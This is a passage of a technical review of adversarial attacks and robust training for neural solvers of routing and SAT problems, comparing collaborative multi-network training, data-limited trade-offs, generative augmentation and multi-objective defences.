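A milder trade-off also appeared under Lu and colleagues' attack, which halves some of the distances. Adversarial training of MatNet on 20-city problems reduced its gap on attacked instances from 0.931% to 0.827% but raised its gap on clean instances from 0.784% to 0.817%.

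Wrong labels cannot explain these results, because POMO trains on the lengths of its own tours, which can be measured correctly on any map, however much an attacker has changed it.

Zhou and colleagues left the attack that adds cities out of their main experiments, partly because they say, citing Geisler and colleagues, that adversarial training with it causes no trade-off. But Geisler and colleagues report retraining results only for NeuroSAT, so their results don't show how training on maps with added cities would affect the clean gap of a network such as ConvTSP.

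### Three networks that share the work

Zhou and colleagues reduced the trade-off by training several networks together. Their method starts with three copies of the trained POMO and repeats these steps:

1. Draw 64 new clean maps.
2. Attack each network separately, which gives three altered versions of every map.
3. Make one more altered version with a joint attack. At each step, find the network with the shortest tour on the current map, and move the cities in a way that should make that network do worse.
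4. Run all three networks on the resulting 320 maps and record the lengths of their tours.
5. Give the maps and tour lengths to a small extra network, the router, which scores how useful each map would be for training each network.
6. Train each network on the 64 maps with the highest scores for it. A map may go to several networks or to none.
7. Run the networks on all the maps again. Reward the router according to how much the best of the three tours has improved.

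After training, the router is no longer needed. All three networks solve each new map, and the system returns the shortest of their tours.

The joint attack targets the best network because the system returns only the best tour, so making another network worse would not change the answer. In the main experiments, each attack took only one step. The joint attack therefore moved the cities once, against the network that does best on the original map. That network's own attack does the same, apart from random differences in step size and sampled tours. The joint attack can switch networks only if it takes two or more steps. In a smaller experiment with two steps, removing the router did more harm than removing the joint attack.

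One network came to do best on clean maps and another on attacked ones. The system as a whole is both accurate and robust, but largely because its networks specialise in different kinds of map.

Collaborative training also helped on unfamiliar maps. On maps where a simulated explosion had pushed cities away from a random centre, the original POMO had a gap of 0.238%. Ordinary adversarial training raised this to 0.364%, while the three collaborating networks had a gap of 0.084%.

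Some of the advantage comes from having three attempts at every map. The clean gap of 0.118% uses the best of three tours, while the original POMO's 0.144% comes from a single network. Three copies of POMO with further ordinary training would have been a fairer comparison. The joint attack would also have been a harder test for a group of networks than the fresh attack, in which each attacked map targets only one network and the other two may still find a good tour.

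The comparison with three separately trained networks avoids the first of these problems, since both systems get three attempts. Collaborative training took 85 hours, while separate training took 32. When the separate networks trained for about as long as the collaborating ones, they reached 0.246% on clean maps and 0.278% on the fixed attacked maps, while the collaborating networks reached 0.118% and 0.236%. The longer training time therefore explains little of the difference.

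### Limited capacity and other causes

The two sets of findings are compatible. Geisler and colleagues argue that a sufficiently expressive class of networks contains one that is both accurate and robust. POMO has about a million parameters and is not exact even on clean maps, so their argument does not guarantee that adversarial training will leave its gap on clean maps unchanged. Zhou and colleagues attribute the trade-off mainly to this limited capacity. In support, they found that adding separately trained networks partly removed the trade-off, although nine such networks still did worse than three collaborating ones.

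A larger single network helped much less. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of POMO with 3.64 million parameters, about as many as three ordinary copies combined. After adversarial training, its gap was about 0.335% on clean maps, compared with 0.365% for the small network, and 0.406% on attacked maps, compared with 0.390%. This suggests that the number of parameters is not the main limit. Three networks also get three attempts at every map and can learn different ways of building a tour.

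The choice of training maps was probably another cause. Zhou and colleagues' ordinary adversarial training used only altered maps, while the hardness-weighted method also used clean ones. With three networks each, the clean gap was 0.255% for ordinary training and 0.135% for the hardness-weighted method. Adding clean maps and weighting together reduced the clean gap about as much as going from one network to three did. Some trade-off remained, as the gap on the fixed attacked maps rose slightly, from 0.295% to 0.344%.

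The results after ordinary adversarial training also contradict one premise of the no-trade-off argument. The single network had a smaller gap under fresh attack (0.330%) than on clean maps (0.365%), and the difference was larger for 200 cities (1.15% under attack and 2.15% on clean maps). If the attacker could leave a map unchanged and always chose the worst version, the gap under attack could never be smaller than the clean gap. But the attack moved the cities on every map, so doing well on the altered maps did not guarantee doing well on the originals.

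Too little training data can also cause a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, even if the labels are correct and the model class contains a perfect model. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear models in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*.

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), for which y = 1. Many linear rules fit this example. A common method chooses the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, which is y = x₃. Now add the example (1, 1, 0), for which y is also 1. The smallest rule that fits both is

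y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃.

The extra example was correct, but it made the model depend on x₂, which has no effect on y. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. With enough further examples, the model would learn the true rule. Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar pattern in image recognition, where adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy by less as they added labelled images.

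This explanation fits NeuroSAT better than POMO. Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on 50,000 formulas, while Selsam and colleagues had used millions. Zhou and colleagues trained their networks on 5 million further maps of 100 cities and could easily generate more. Repeating the NeuroSAT experiment with the 5% budget and a much larger set of formulas would test the explanation. If the harm disappeared, a shortage of data would be the likely cause.

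Raghunathan and colleagues also studied a remedy, which trains the robust model to fit the labelled examples and their alterations, and to agree with an ordinary model on extra unlabelled examples. For linear regression without noise, they proved that this improves robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy. Zhou and colleagues say that such methods do not carry over directly to routing, because they need known answers or alterations too small to change the answer. A SAT version might work, since unlabelled formulas are easy to generate. The alterations would have to leave the answer unchanged whether or not the formula is satisfiable, as adding clauses by resolution does.

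Adding a conventional search can also make a solver both accurate and robust. DIMES, like ConvTSP, predicts which edges belong to a good tour. With greedy decoding, its gap was 14.65% on clean maps of 100 cities and 19.29% on the fixed attacked maps. With Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many changes to a tour, the gaps fell to 0.05% and 0.19%. Zhou and colleagues point out that this search can find good tours even when the network's predictions contain almost no information, so the result does not show that the network itself is robust.

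### More varied training maps

Researchers can also train a network on a wider variety of maps instead of attacking its existing training maps. Li, Bae and colleagues do this with a generative model in *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem*. They wanted to improve on the hardness-adaptive training of Zhang and colleagues, which starts from uniformly random maps and moves the cities by one gradient step. In a square with sides of length 1, that step typically changed a coordinate by only about 0.02, so the training maps stayed close to uniform. A network trained this way still did badly on maps with large empty spaces, where its tours sometimes crossed themselves.

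Li and colleagues first made maps with clusters of varying sizes and trained a variational autoencoder on them. One of the autoencoder's two networks compresses each map into a short list of numbers, and the other reconstructs the map from the list. Giving the second network random lists let them generate new maps, including mixtures of tight clusters and scattered cities. They applied the hardness-adaptive step to these maps and trained a tour-building network on the result. The reward depends only on the tours the network builds, so the maps need no labels.

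The test set was 10,000 maps, each made by drawing 50 points at random from instances in TSPLIB, a collection of real travelling salesman problems. The new method's average gap was 1.83%, almost the same as the 1.82% from hardness-adaptive training alone, but it did better in the worst cases. The table gives each method's average gap on the maps where it did worst, and the results with one part of the new method removed.

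| Worst maps | Hardness-adaptive training alone | Full method | Without the generative model | Without the hardness-adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.5% | 13.4% | 9.9% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.1% | 18.7% | 13.7% | 16.3% | 12.2% |

Without the generative model, the network trained directly on the handmade clustered maps and still achieved about 70% of the improvement on the worst 1% of maps and half of it on the worst 0.1%. Much of the benefit therefore came from including clusters at all. The hardness-adaptive step added little, and on the worst 0.1% the network did slightly better without it.

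The network still does very badly on some maps. On artificial maps with clustered cities, the average gap fell from 9.1% to 5.7%, but on the worst 1% of those maps it was still almost 70%, down from 220%. The main results leave out uniformly random maps, on which the network had originally trained, so they don't show whether it lost accuracy there. All the tests also used maps of 50 cities from fixed distributions, and none included an attack on the finished network.

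*Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) uses a related method to generate formulas that resemble those in a particular benchmark. It starts from either a satisfying assignment or an explicit contradiction, so the labels are known without running a solver. Like other efficient generators, this one must miss some unsatisfiable formulas unless NP = coNP, but it can still help if the benchmark contains few of the formulas it misses.

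### A defence for several objectives

Liu and colleagues developed a defence for networks that balance competing objectives, such as distance and cost. In each of 200 epochs, they combine the same set of altered instances, taken from their attack on the original network, with 10,000 new clean instances.

The defence also looks for preferences that the network handles badly. For each batch, it picks a preference, makes several slightly different versions of it, and trains on the version with the highest loss. The loss is the largest weighted distance from an ideal value:

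max over k of λ_k · |f_k − z_k*|,

where λ_k is the weight on objective k, f_k is the solution's value for that objective, and z_k* is the ideal value.

A loss can be high for reasons other than a weakness in the network. Suppose a solution is 10 units from the ideal on one objective and 2 units on the other. With equal weights its loss is 5, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the same solution has a loss of 6. The method may therefore favour preferences that put more weight on the objective with the larger distance, even where the network is doing as well as possible.

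The networks were tested on instances with clustered data. The table gives their hypervolume gaps relative to a conventional method, before and after the defence, for problems of size 100. A negative gap means the network did better than the conventional method.

| Problem | EMNH | PMOCO | CNH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tours with two objectives | 1.19% → 0.57% | 1.40% → 0.06% | 0.85% → −0.09% |
| Delivery routes | 2.11% → −1.96% | 2.75% → −0.31% | 1.67% → −2.01% |
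| Packing (knapsack) | 1.49% → 0.96% | 1.91% → 1.04% | 1.47% → 0.60% |

The defence also helped on larger clean instances. On tours of 150 cities with two objectives, PMOCO's gap fell from 1.69% to 0.81% and CNH's from 1.48% to 0.63%. The gains were smaller at 200 cities, where PMOCO's gap fell from 2.29% to 2.17% and CNH's from 2.21% to 1.54%. Clean performance may have held up because half of each training batch was clean. But the defended networks also trained for 200 more epochs than the originals, and extra training on clean instances alone might have produced some of the gains.

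Liu and colleagues do not report a new attack on the defended networks. All the altered instances used in training came from attacks on the original networks, so a new attack might find different weaknesses. The results show that the defence improves performance on clustered instances, but not that it makes the networks harder to attack. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) proposes that experimental papers routinely report the hardest instances that a fixed-budget adversarial search finds against their own solver. Running the same search before and after a defence would show whether the network had become more robust.
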